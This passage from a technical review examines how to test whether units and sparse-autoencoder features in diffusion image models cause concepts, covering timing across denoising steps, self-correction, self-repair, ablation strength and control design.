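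Features may change less between steps in other networks. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) found that layers 10 to 25 of a video transformer computed almost the same features at every step. After fine-tuning, the model still made high-quality videos when it skipped its middle layers after the first five steps. The features in these layers seem to keep their meaning across steps, although fine-tuning may have taught the remaining layers to make up for the missing ones.

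### Features for what changes

The residualized method, ReSAE, extracts features from the part of the activations that the linear map does not predict. It represents each image position by its first activation and the five remainders that follow, and trains one sparse autoencoder on all six together. Each feature therefore has its own time course. Of the 3,840 features, 64% had at least three-fifths of their change between two neighbouring sampled steps, compared with 4% when the autoencoder was trained on the original activations.

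To test whether these time courses are informative, they switched prompts at one of four known steps. They compared each run with an unswitched one, took the five features that differed most, and used those features' time courses to estimate when the switch occurred. The estimate was right in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The version trained on the original activations scored 25%, because it assigned nearly every switch to the earliest option.

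This shows that the features indicate when a change entered the activations. The researchers do not establish what the features mean or whether they cause anything in the picture. The five features also do not indicate what kind of edit was made.

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, handled time differently. They trained one dictionary per layer of PixArt-α and used it at every step, but rescaled and shifted the activations according to the timestep before encoding them:

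$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t$$

Each feature then has a single direction for the whole run, while the encoder can adjust to changes in the activations. With the better of two training procedures, this gave a modest benefit, reducing the error on new data from 0.0126 to 0.0102 and raising cosine similarity from 0.962 to 0.964. Mazur and colleagues found that the same kind of adjustment mattered more for FLUX's text activations. Without it, their dictionaries had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

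The ReSAE study compared several designs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including separate dictionaries for each step, the approach that Tinaz and colleagues took. In this test, a trained classifier estimated when the prompt had switched, using either all the features or the five most informative ones. The last column gives the gain in CLIP similarity to a new prompt when the researchers steered images with each dictionary and allowed the same amount of change to the picture:

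| Dictionary | Follows a feature across steps | Correct with all features | Correct with five | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | Yes | 45% | 40% | 0.337 |
| Trained on original trajectories | Yes | 31% | 33% | 0.330 |
| One shared by all steps | Yes | 35% | 32% | 0.204 |
| Separate for each step, trained on remainders | No | 63% | 42% | 0.365 |

Separate dictionaries have an advantage in identifying when the switch happens, because each feature belongs to one denoising step, so an active feature indicates the step. With only five features, they did about as well as ReSAE.

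The researchers also compared ReSAE with a TIDE-style dictionary on a diffusion transformer, switching the image class at one of three steps. With five features, accuracy was 62% for ReSAE and 54% for the TIDE-style dictionary. But a classifier given only the overall size of the change in the TIDE-style features was 90% accurate, so this task doesn't require features with a clear meaning. When the researchers removed differences in size, the two dictionaries performed about equally with five features.

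Better timing didn't clearly improve control, since most differences in steering were within measurement uncertainty. Steering with a plain difference between average activations, without a dictionary, achieved a gain of 0.319. The steering also continued throughout denoising, so it doesn't show whether a feature that ReSAE places in the middle of a run has its effect there. Ablating that feature at one step at a time would test this.

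## Do later denoising steps undo an intervention?

An intervention at one denoising step affects the finished image only through later steps, which might remove its effect. At each step, the network predicts a clean image that is roughly the average of the images that could have produced the noisy one. If an ablation leaves an odd patch in the noisy image, the network may treat the patch as noise and leave it out of the next prediction. This self-correction would make a single-step ablation understate what a unit does.

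A small final effect can come from self-correction, dilution or self-repair, and the finished image looks the same in all three cases. In the approximation $\Delta x_0 \approx P_t\,k_t\,J_t\,d$, self-correction makes $P_t$ small. Dilution means that $k_t$ is small because one step moves the image very little. Self-repair means that $J_t$ is small because later layers compensate within the same pass.

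### One kind of image

In the simplest case, an "image" is a single number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance-exploding form of diffusion adds noise without shrinking the image, so $x_s = x_0 + s\,n$ at noise level $s$. The best clean prediction is $x_s/(1+s^2)$, and the deterministic sampler follows

$$\frac{dx}{ds} = \frac{x - \hat{x}_0}{s} = \frac{s\,x}{1+s^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_0 = \frac{x_s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

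A nudge at noise level $s$ therefore ends up multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. This is about 0.10 at $s=10$ and 0.71 at $s=1$.

The early nudge shrinks by 90% during sampling because the whole distribution shrinks by the same factor, not because the sampler corrects it. At $s=10$ the noisy values have a standard deviation of about 10, so a nudge of 1 is a tenth of the spread, and it is still a tenth of the spread at the end. In the form of diffusion that DDIM uses, which scales the image down as it adds noise, the spread stays at 1 throughout and the nudge stays the same size.

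The sampler corrects changes in a stronger sense when images vary more in some directions than in others. A nudge in a direction with variance $v$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{v/(v+s^2)}$. At $s=1$, it keeps 71% of its size if $v=1$ but only 10% if $v=0.01$, so the sampler removes most of a change that real images rarely show. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) gives the limiting case, in which a nudge has no effect on the result if the training images don't vary in its direction. Random disturbances are mostly of this kind, but a unit that draws trees presumably pushes the image in a direction where real images do differ.

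Adding fresh random noise at each step weakens early changes further. In the Gaussian example, the factor becomes $1/(1+s^2)$, or about 0.01 at $s=10$, even when both runs use the same random draws.

### Two kinds of image

Now suppose the data form two equal clusters, with cats centred on −3 and dogs on +3, each with variance 1. Under the deterministic sampler, moving a value from 10 to 11 at $s=10$ changes the result from 3.41 to 3.54, so the nudge of 1 shrinks to 0.13. Moving a value from −0.5 to 0.5 at the same step changes the result from −1.23 to 1.23, so the nudge grows to 2.45 and the result crosses from the cat side to the dog side.

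The table shows the share of all runs in which a nudge towards the dog cluster turns a cat into a dog. The size of the nudge is always 1 in the third column, and a tenth of the spread at that noise level in the fourth.

| Noise level $s$ | Factor with one Gaussian | Runs that switch, nudge of 1 | Runs that switch, nudge of a tenth of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
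| 3 | 0.32 | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.2% | 0.05% |

A denoising run can shrink a nudge that stays within one kind of image and amplify one that crosses between kinds. When the run is most sensitive depends on how we set the nudge's size at each noise level. A nudge of fixed size has the most effect in the middle of the run, while one that scales with the spread has the most effect at the start.

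In *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare interventions that shift the probability distribution over whole trajectories by the same amount. The size of this shift limits how much the distribution of finished images can change, but doesn't determine it. In their tests on trained models, matched interventions had different effects depending on the sampling stage and on whether they changed coarse or fine detail.

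The effect of a nudge also depends on the sampler. A nudge of 1 at $s=100$ raises the chance of a dog by 0.4 percentage points under the deterministic sampler, but by only about 0.015 percentage points when the sampler adds fresh noise at each step.

### When a run commits

Theory and experiments on trained models both suggest that the kind of image a run produces is settled within fairly short periods. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed a dataset of two points, −1 and +1, with a sampler that adds fresh noise. At first the sampler pulls every run towards 0. When $\alpha$ reaches about 0.41, the point 0 becomes unstable and each run moves towards −1 or +1. Disturbances near that moment grow and determine which point the run reaches. Disturbances well before it fade as the run returns to 0, and those well after it fade as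 the run returns to the point it was already approaching.

Raya and Ambrogioni skipped the earliest steps in trained models by giving the network pure noise at a lower noise level than usual. As they skipped more steps, image quality stayed about the same up to a point, then fell sharply. The models evidently didn't need their earliest steps, but that doesn't prove that an intervention at those steps would disappear.

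Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, tested the timing of commitment by copying runs. They stopped a run partway, continued it twice with different random noise, and checked whether the two finished images belonged to the same class. With two classes to choose from, copies made early agreed about half the time, and copies made late almost always agreed. The theory predicts that the change occurs near

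$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\Lambda}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. This described the results well on five image datasets. For tiny 16×16 pictures of pandas and seashores, the predicted $\alpha$ is 0.33. For larger LSUN scenes it is 0.017, so those runs commit at much higher noise. In the cat-and-dog example $\Lambda$ is 10, which corresponds to $s=3$, the row of the table where a nudge of 1 switched the most runs.

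Biroli and colleagues also found a second, later transition in models trained on few enough images to memorise them. After it, both copies ended at the same training image. An intervention on such a run would leave almost no trace in the finished picture unless it diverted the run from that image.

In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) studied a different procedure, which adds noise to a finished image and then denoises it. Starting from a brown cat, a little noise gives another brown cat, more noise gives a cat of any colour, and still more gives any image at all. They proved that a range of noise levels gives a random cat if cats differ less from each other than from everything else. The range begins at a noising time that grows with the logarithm of the largest distance between brown cats and other cats, and ends at one that grows with the logarithm of the smallest distance between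 cats and other images. The model therefore determines the largest differences first during generation.

Their experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1 show how narrow the windows can be. They made 250 pictures of cars with a 500-step schedule and added different amounts of noise to them. Between 480 and 490 steps of noise, the share of cars that kept their original background fell by 25%. Most of the change in colour came between 450 and 470 steps, which suggests that the model sets the background before the colour. In portraits of laboratory technicians on a 100-step schedule, agreement with the original gender fell from over 80% to about 50% between 80 and 84 steps.

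These tests are small and use labels from CLIP. The theorem also requires clearly separated groups, so it doesn't cover attributes that vary continuously, such as height. A unit that makes hair slightly darker may have no critical window. *Blink of an eye* (2025) extends the theory to a wider range of data and to language models, and *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same transitions in diffusion models of discrete data.

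All of these studies measure when a class or attribute becomes settled, as the prompt-switching tests did. They don't intervene on units.

### A small effect after fifty steps

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *ReState*, come closer to testing self-correction directly, because they intervened at one step and then let sampling continue normally. They tested two interventions meant to remove objects from photographs. The first stopped image positions from attending to the region that contained the object. The second moved the clean prediction in that region towards background from elsewhere in the photograph. They scaled the second to change the clean prediction by the same amount as the first.

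The finished image was scored on a scale where the original object counts as 1 and a real photograph of the scene without it counts as 0. An intervention's effect is the average drop in this score over 163 images. In the four-step model SDXL-Turbo, moving the prediction towards the background had an effect of 0.025 to 0.049, depending on the step. In ordinary SDXL with 50 steps, both interventions had effects of only about 0.001 to 0.004.

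Lee and colleagues conclude that the remaining steps largely "absorbed" a single early intervention. But the difference in step count alone could explain much of the gap between SDXL-Turbo and SDXL, because each of SDXL's 50 steps does less of the denoising than each of SDXL-Turbo's four. Dividing the SDXL-Turbo effects by 12.5, the ratio of the step counts, gives 0.002 to 0.004, close to the effects they measured in SDXL.

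Steps differ in size, so a better comparison uses the sampler's own formula. If an intervention changes the clean prediction by $d$, the next noisy image changes by

$$\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\sigma_t}\right)d$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the current noise level and $\sigma_{t-1}$ is the next. The first of four steps lowers the noise from 14.6 to 4.1 and passes on 72% of the change. The first of 50 steps passes on only about 11%. The table applies this correction to the group's first-step results for the background intervention. The figures for 8 and 16 steps assume evenly spaced steps on SDXL's usual noise schedule.

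| Model | Steps | Final effect | Share passed to the next noisy image | Effect divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 4 | 0.0251 | 0.72 | 0.035 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 8 | 0.0122 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 16 | 0.0059 | 0.31 | 0.019 |
| SDXL | 4 | 0.0088 | 0.72 | 0.012 |
| SDXL | 50 | 0.0012 | 0.11 | 0.011 |

For ordinary SDXL, dilution accounts for nearly all of the difference between four and 50 steps. For SDXL-Turbo, it accounts for roughly half of the drop between four and 16 steps, and the rest could be self-correction. The two models also have different weights, and the effect in SDXL-Turbo was almost three times that in SDXL on the same four-step schedule. The size of $d$ may also differ between rows, because the group matched it to the attention intervention in each setting.

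Another of their tests controls for step size. They moved the first clean prediction a tenth of the way towards the true background, measured how far the next noisy image moved as a result, and divided the final change by that distance. The median ratio was 1.38 for SDXL-Turbo with four steps and 0.30 for SDXL with 50.

This doesn't clearly show that the longer run weakens the change, because the two measurements start at different noise levels, about 4.1 and 11.7. In the one-Gaussian example, contraction of the distribution alone would give ratios of 0.24 and 0.09 at those levels. That would account for a factor of 2.8 out of the observed 4.6, and the different weights could account for some of the rest. A fairer test would use one set of weights, make the same change at the same noise level, and vary only the number of steps that follow.

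Stronger evidence that later steps redraw a region comes from the group's removal method, which replaces most of the clean prediction there instead of nudging it. In SDXL-Turbo, they applied the replacement at different steps and measured how closely the result matched the true background. The measure is peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better:

| Steps with the replacement | Match to the true background (dB) |
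|---|---|
| None | 15.50 |
| First only | 16.85 |
| Second only | 18.18 |
| Third only | 18.47 |
| First three | 18.75 |

The first replacement was the least effective, even though it was the most complete, at over 99%, and the first step passes on the largest share of a change. Dilution would have made it the most effective, so the remaining steps evidently redrew much of the region. They may have drawn a plausible background that differed from the real one, which would lower the score without bringing the object back.

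### Errors that build up

Later steps don't seem to correct everything, since research on exposure bias suggests that the network's own mistakes accumulate. The network trains on properly noised photographs, but during generation it works from its own earlier output, including any errors. *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that a prediction error at one step makes the next noisy image vary more than those used in training. In a 20-step test on small images, this excess variance was largest near the end of the run.

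*Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which errors in the image worsen the noise estimate, which then adds more error to the image. *Alleviating Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models through Sampling with Shifted Time Steps* (2023), however, reports that the error on small images falls at first and then slowly builds up.

*Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) measured the accumulation by adding noise to a photograph, denoising it without adding more random noise, and comparing the result with the original. The difference grew with the number of denoising steps. But the longer runs also started from noisier versions of the photograph, which preserve less of it, so a result that looks unlike the original isn't necessarily faulty.

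Flow-matching models, which learn the direction from noise to image, have the same problem, according to *ReflexFlow* (2025). *Exposure Bias Can Alleviate Itself via Directional and Frequency Rectification* (2026) adds a training target that guides the model back after it drifts, which suggests that models don't learn to do this well enough from ordinary training.

Errors can accumulate even when later steps partly correct them. Suppose a sampler makes the same error $e$ at noise levels 10, 3, 1 and 0.1 in the one-Gaussian example. The errors shrink to $0.10e$, $0.32e$, $0.71e$ and $1.00e$, but they still add up to about $2.1e$, mostly from the last two.

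Ablating a unit at every step resembles a repeated error, whereas ablating it at one step is a single disturbance. Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast when they blocked attention to the object in 50-step SDXL. The match was 11.57 dB when they blocked it for eight early steps, 12.47 dB for eight late steps, and 17.17 dB for the last 38 steps, which is close to the 17.86 dB from blocking it throughout. A single-step ablation with no visible effect is therefore poor evidence that a unit is unimportant over the whole run.

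### Repair within a single pass

Self-repair happens before the next denoising step begins. The evidence for it comes mainly from language models, where researchers have found that later layers partly make up for a component that they switch off. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied attention heads, which pass information between words. A head can raise the model's score for the correct next word directly, and it can also influence later layers. Rushing and Nanda define

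$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

Self-repair occurred in several families of language model on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score rose after an ablation. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which divides the activations by their overall size. Ablating an attention head usually shrinks the activations, so the division leaves everything else relatively larger. Diffusion networks also contain normalisation layers, so a similar effect is plausible in them. Some of the remaining repair came from a small set of neurons that normally erase part of what the head writes, and that erase less when the head is ablated.

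Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of compensation doesn't need the network to react to damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of an important neuron's true-or-false signal. At $\lambda=1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent and at −1 it is reversed. In that range, a later component's contribution to the answer followed a nearly straight line:

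$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A hypothetical component has an own contribution of 1 and a slope $\gamma$ of −3. It normally contributes −2, which opposes the answer. Ablating the signal removes this opposition, and the component contributes +1. The same rule applies in both cases, even though the component seems to have started compensating for the ablation.

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose components with an easily readable link to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may be lower among other components. They also tested mainly one task, at one position in the text.

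Their analysis also shows that zeroing a unit can do more than remove its signal. If a unit's activation is 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones, the signal is absent at the midpoint, 3. Setting the unit to 0 corresponds to $\lambda=-3$, well past a complete reversal. Zeroing a unit in a diffusion model could overshoot in the same way.

Comparing the noise estimate with and without an ablation, at the step where the ablation is applied, helps distinguish self-repair from self-correction. That estimate already includes the effect of any self-repair, which happens within the pass, but self-correction happens only in later steps. If an ablation leaves the finished image almost unchanged, as removing attention sinks did, the comparison can show whether the effect disappeared within the pass or over the later steps.

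## What would show that a unit causes a concept in a diffusion model?

In a GAN, researchers measured a unit's average causal effect with one intervention in a single pass. In a diffusion model, they also have to choose which denoising steps and guidance runs to intervene in and how strongly, and they have more explanations to rule out when the image changes.

A careful test compares three finished images for each prompt: one from an unmodified run, one with the chosen units off and one with randomly selected units off. If $s_c(x)$ measures how much of concept $c$ appears in image $x$, and $S$ is the set of steps at which the units are off, the result over $n$ prompts is

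$$D(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s_c(x_i^{\text{random}}) - s_c(x_i^{\text{chosen}})\Big]$$

A positive value means switching off the chosen units removed more of the concept than switching off the random ones. The unmodified image cancels out of this formula, but the researcher still needs it to see how much each intervention changed the picture.

### Runs that differ in only one way

All three runs need the same prompt, starting noise and settings, and the same random draws if the sampler adds fresh noise. Otherwise a tree may vanish because the new noise produced a different scene.

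The code used to make an intervention could itself change the image. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Fangzheng Wu and Brian Summa checked for this by running Stable Diffusion 3 with their modified attention code installed but the intervention turned off. All 100 images matched those from the unmodified model pixel for pixel.

The choice of steps matters because units can take effect at different times. Surkov and colleagues tested features in different parts of a 25-step SDXL run. In their examples, features from the colour and texture block began to take effect later than features from the composition block.

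With classifier-free guidance, the researcher must also state whether the intervention changes the run with the prompt, the run without it, or both, because a feature added to both can have no visible effect. When Wu and Summa made the same intervention at different guidance scales, the LPIPS distance from the unmodified image rose from 0.07 at a scale of 3 to 0.19 at 7.5 and 0.31 at 12.

### How far to turn a unit down

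Setting a unit to zero can overshoot, reversing its signal instead of removing it. Setting it to its average removes more of the signal in some datasets than in others, because the average depends on how common the concept is. For example, if a unit averages 4 where there are trees and 2 elsewhere, its overall average is 2.2 when trees cover a tenth of the image area and 3 when they cover half.

Ahmad and colleagues call zeroing and averaging uncontrolled doses for this reason, and instead vary the strength of the intervention in small steps. In a diffusion model, typical activations also change during the run, so the researcher has to measure them at each denoising step.

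The effect of changing a feature can depend heavily on the strength of the change. In an experiment on FLUX.1-schnell, Mazur and colleagues amplified features for "right" and reversed features for "left" in prompts that placed a red object on the left. When they scaled the activations by 3 and −3, the layout stayed the same in 98.8% of images. At 10 and −10, the red object moved to the right half in 85% of images. At 30 and −30, 59 of 80 images became unrecognisable. Someone who tested only one of these strengths could have concluded that the features do nothing, that they control position, or that changing them breaks the model.

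### What the random units rule out

Any large enough disturbance can remove a tree, so the random units used for comparison must match the chosen ones in number and in the size of the change. They should also come from the same layer and be active in the picture, since zeroing a value already near zero changes almost nothing.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives an example from networks that process images rather than generate them. The researchers added equally strong noise to the same number of features in the same image, and varied only whether the features belonged to the circuit they had identified. At the strongest noise level, disturbing the circuit raised the prediction error (negative log-likelihood) by 1.45 to 3.40, compared with at most 0.006 for random features.

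When Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for reflections, they also suppressed two other features from the same layer at the same strength as a control, which left all 85 images unchanged. They had chosen those two because their direct influence was only about 1% of the main feature's, so this was an easier test than suppressing random features would have been.

### Measuring the concept and the damage

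A segmenter can measure the area of trees in the finished image, and a question-answering model can detect whether there are any. It is useful to have both, because a yes-or-no answer can miss a partial effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a partial effect in the language model GPT-2. Ablating a feature for a person's name weakened the model's preference for that name. But with fifteen such features ablated together, the model still preferred the right name for 98% of prompts, so the features contributed to the answer but weren't necessary for it.

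Researchers also need to check automatic judges against human annotators. Mazur's group suppressed features for things associated with baseball, such as gloves and batters. In 87.5% of images, annotators judged that the bat had kept its shape but was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat. A vision-language model gave the same judgement for only 37.5% of images, because it still labelled many of the plain sticks as bats. In most of the other experiments, its rates were within seven percentage points of the annotators'.

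The researcher also has to measure what else changed. The same group tried to correct objects that the model drew in red despite the prompt, such as a stop sign that was supposed to be white, by suppressing a feature for red and three other features. One way of choosing the other three left only 0.8% of objects red but destroyed the object in 75.8% of images. Another left 4.2% red and destroyed the object in 13.8% of images. A researcher who measured only redness would have chosen the more destructive set.

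Ablation tests whether the model depends on the units to draw the concept, while insertion tests whether the units can produce it. Insertion can also show that a label is misleading. When prompts asked for five objects, FLUX.1-schnell drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying the features labeled "five" raised the average to 6.4, and amplifying those labeled "four" raised it to 5.5. The features for larger numbers produced more objects, but none set an exact count.

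### A worked case: attention sinks

Wu and Summa tested whether Stable Diffusion 3 needs its attention sinks (the positions that receive the most attention) to follow a prompt. The same test design would work for units, although sinks are positions and don't stand for a concept.

For each attention head and denoising step, they calculated the average attention that position $j$ received from all $N$ positions:

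$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}$$

They then blocked the position with the highest value. In layer 12, this reduced the top sink's share from about 9.5% to less than 0.001%. They did this for 553 prompts and paired each image with an unmodified one generated from the same starting noise. They then used CLIP to measure how well both images matched the prompt.

A small or noisy study can miss a real effect, so a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two conditions are equal. Wu and Summa therefore set an equivalence margin of 0.002, about 0.6% of a typical score, and treated smaller changes as negligible. The average change was −0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0017 to +0.0007. This interval lies inside the margin, which is good evidence that the average text match stayed about the same. A separate question-answering model also detected no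 drop.

An average can still hide rare failures. If losing the main object lowered an image's score by 0.05, and 4% of images lost it, the average would fall by only 0.002.

The evidence about timing is weaker. Removing sinks during only the first, middle or last fifth of the run hardly changed the text match, but these tests used only 32 prompts. In another 32-prompt test, of blocking strength, the interval for full removal ran from −0.0034 to +0.0025, wider than the margin. The timing results therefore make a large effect unlikely but, unlike the main test, can't establish equivalence.

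### Changing the path and changing the meaning

The intervention changed the pictures, although the text match held. Wu and Summa tested a stronger version on 64 prompts, blocking the top sink in every head of layer 12. The LPIPS distance from the unmodified image was 0.347, compared with 0.053 when they blocked one random position. The example pictures had different layouts, viewpoints or styles but still showed what the prompt asked for.

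An intervention can therefore change a run's path without changing the meaning of the result, just as a new starting noise gives a different picture of the same subject. A large LPIPS distance shows that the path changed, but detecting a change in meaning requires a measure of the concept. Conversely, adding glasses to a face changes the meaning but alters few pixels.

An ablation can also appear to remove a concept when it only changes the sampling path. Suppose half of all starting noises produce pictures with trees, and the ablation makes each run produce a random picture from the model's usual output instead. Half of the pictures with trees would lose them, and just as many treeless pictures would gain them. A researcher who tested only pictures with trees would see only the losses and conclude that the units cause trees.

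Insertion tests have the opposite risk. Sammani and colleagues sensibly chose starting noises that didn't already produce the concept, but any disturbance could then add it to some images by chance. Counting both gains and losses over all starting noises avoids this bias.

Using the same number of random units as chosen units may not be enough either. Wu and Summa matched the number of blocked positions but not the amount of attention they removed. A random one of the more than 4,200 positions receives about 0.02% of the attention on average, while a sink can receive up to 9.5%, so blocking several hundred random positions would be a fairer control. Without that control, the sixfold difference may reflect only how much attention the sinks receive. For units, a researcher could increase the intervention on random units until it changes the picture as much as the intervention on the chosen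 units does.

Removing sinks may also have changed more than the path. Wu and Summa measured the Fréchet Inception Distance between modified and unmodified pictures, which was 432 for even the mildest intervention, compared with 115 when only the starting noise changed. New starting noise changes individual pictures but not the kind of picture the model tends to make, so the larger distance suggests a systematic change in appearance. Blocking 10 or 50 sinks also lowered a learned human-preference score more than blocking random positions did, while the text match stayed about the same. The study's findings about meaning cover only what the text-match scores can detect.

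### One unit, several conclusions

Whether a unit seems to matter can depend on which steps are chosen. In an invented example, a researcher switches off a set of units in a 50-step model and counts how many of 200 pictures with trees lose their trees. Switching off random units instead changes the pictures as much as switching off the chosen ones.

| Steps with the units off | Trees lost, chosen units | Trees lost, random units |
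|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 2% | 1% |
| 1 to 10 | 30% | 4% |
| 21 to 30 | 1% | 1% |
| All 50 | 60% | 6% |
| All except 1 to 10 | 12% | 3% |

Someone would conclude that the units are irrelevant after testing only step 5 or only steps 21 to 30, but that they are causal after testing steps 1 to 10.

A null result at one step is weak evidence against a causal role, because dilution or self-repair may hide the effect, and the same units may supply the missing signal at the next step. The sample may also be too small to reveal an effect. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed cat features in the last two steps, none of 36 images lost the cat. Even if the images were independent, the true rate of loss could be as high as about 8%.

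A positive result from turning the units off at every denoising step shows that the model depends on them during denoising, but not at which steps. Like successful concept removal, it also doesn't show that the units hold the concept.

In the last row, leaving the units on for only the first ten steps preserves most of the trees, so their early activity matters most. The second row is less informative about timing on its own, because switching the units off in only those steps removes half as many trees as switching them off throughout.

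The full test uses 200 prompts, five sets of steps, three strengths, both insertion and ablation, and a random control for each, which comes to 12,000 images plus the unmodified ones. At five seconds an image, that is about 17 hours on one graphics card. This is practical for one promising set of units but not for every channel in a layer.

### Which findings meet the test?

None of the main studies of neurons, features and edits combines every part of the test:

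| Study | Steps compared | Comparison | Side effects | Insertion or ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hintersdorf and colleagues (neurons) | None, off throughout | Random neurons in the same layers | Image quality | Ablation |
| Surkov and colleagues (features) | In examples | Neurons and a plain direction | LPIPS | Both |
| Tinaz and colleagues (features) | Three stages | Chance level for object position | LPIPS for style edits | Both in one edit |
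| Mazur and colleagues (cat features) | First two and last two | Same suppression at other steps | Not scored | Ablation |
| UCE (weight edit) | None, active throughout | Other editing methods | Other concepts | Redirects the concept |

Hintersdorf's group has the best control for a claim about neurons, but that control concerns the copying of training images, not a general concept. The studies that zero weights to remove a style or object can't show when the model uses those weights.

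The best evidence for insertion comes from features. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o describe features in the composition block, based on images that activated them. They then turned on each feature alone in that block, with an empty prompt. The generated images matched the descriptions almost as well as images that naturally activated the feature (CLIP similarity of 0.19 against 0.21), while random images scored 0.12. This supports a causal role for the features, but the experiment doesn't test timing because it used a single denoising step.

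The cat experiment by Mazur and colleagues comes closest to a full test of timing. It used matched starting noises, the same strength at early and late steps, and annotators who didn't know which images were which. A full test would also use random text features as a control at the early steps, and a milder ablation than multiplying the activations by −30.

Researchers test weight edits such as UCE well for side effects by checking many other concepts. But Lu and colleagues report that researchers have recovered seemingly erased concepts, so a concept's absence under ordinary prompts doesn't prove that it was removed.
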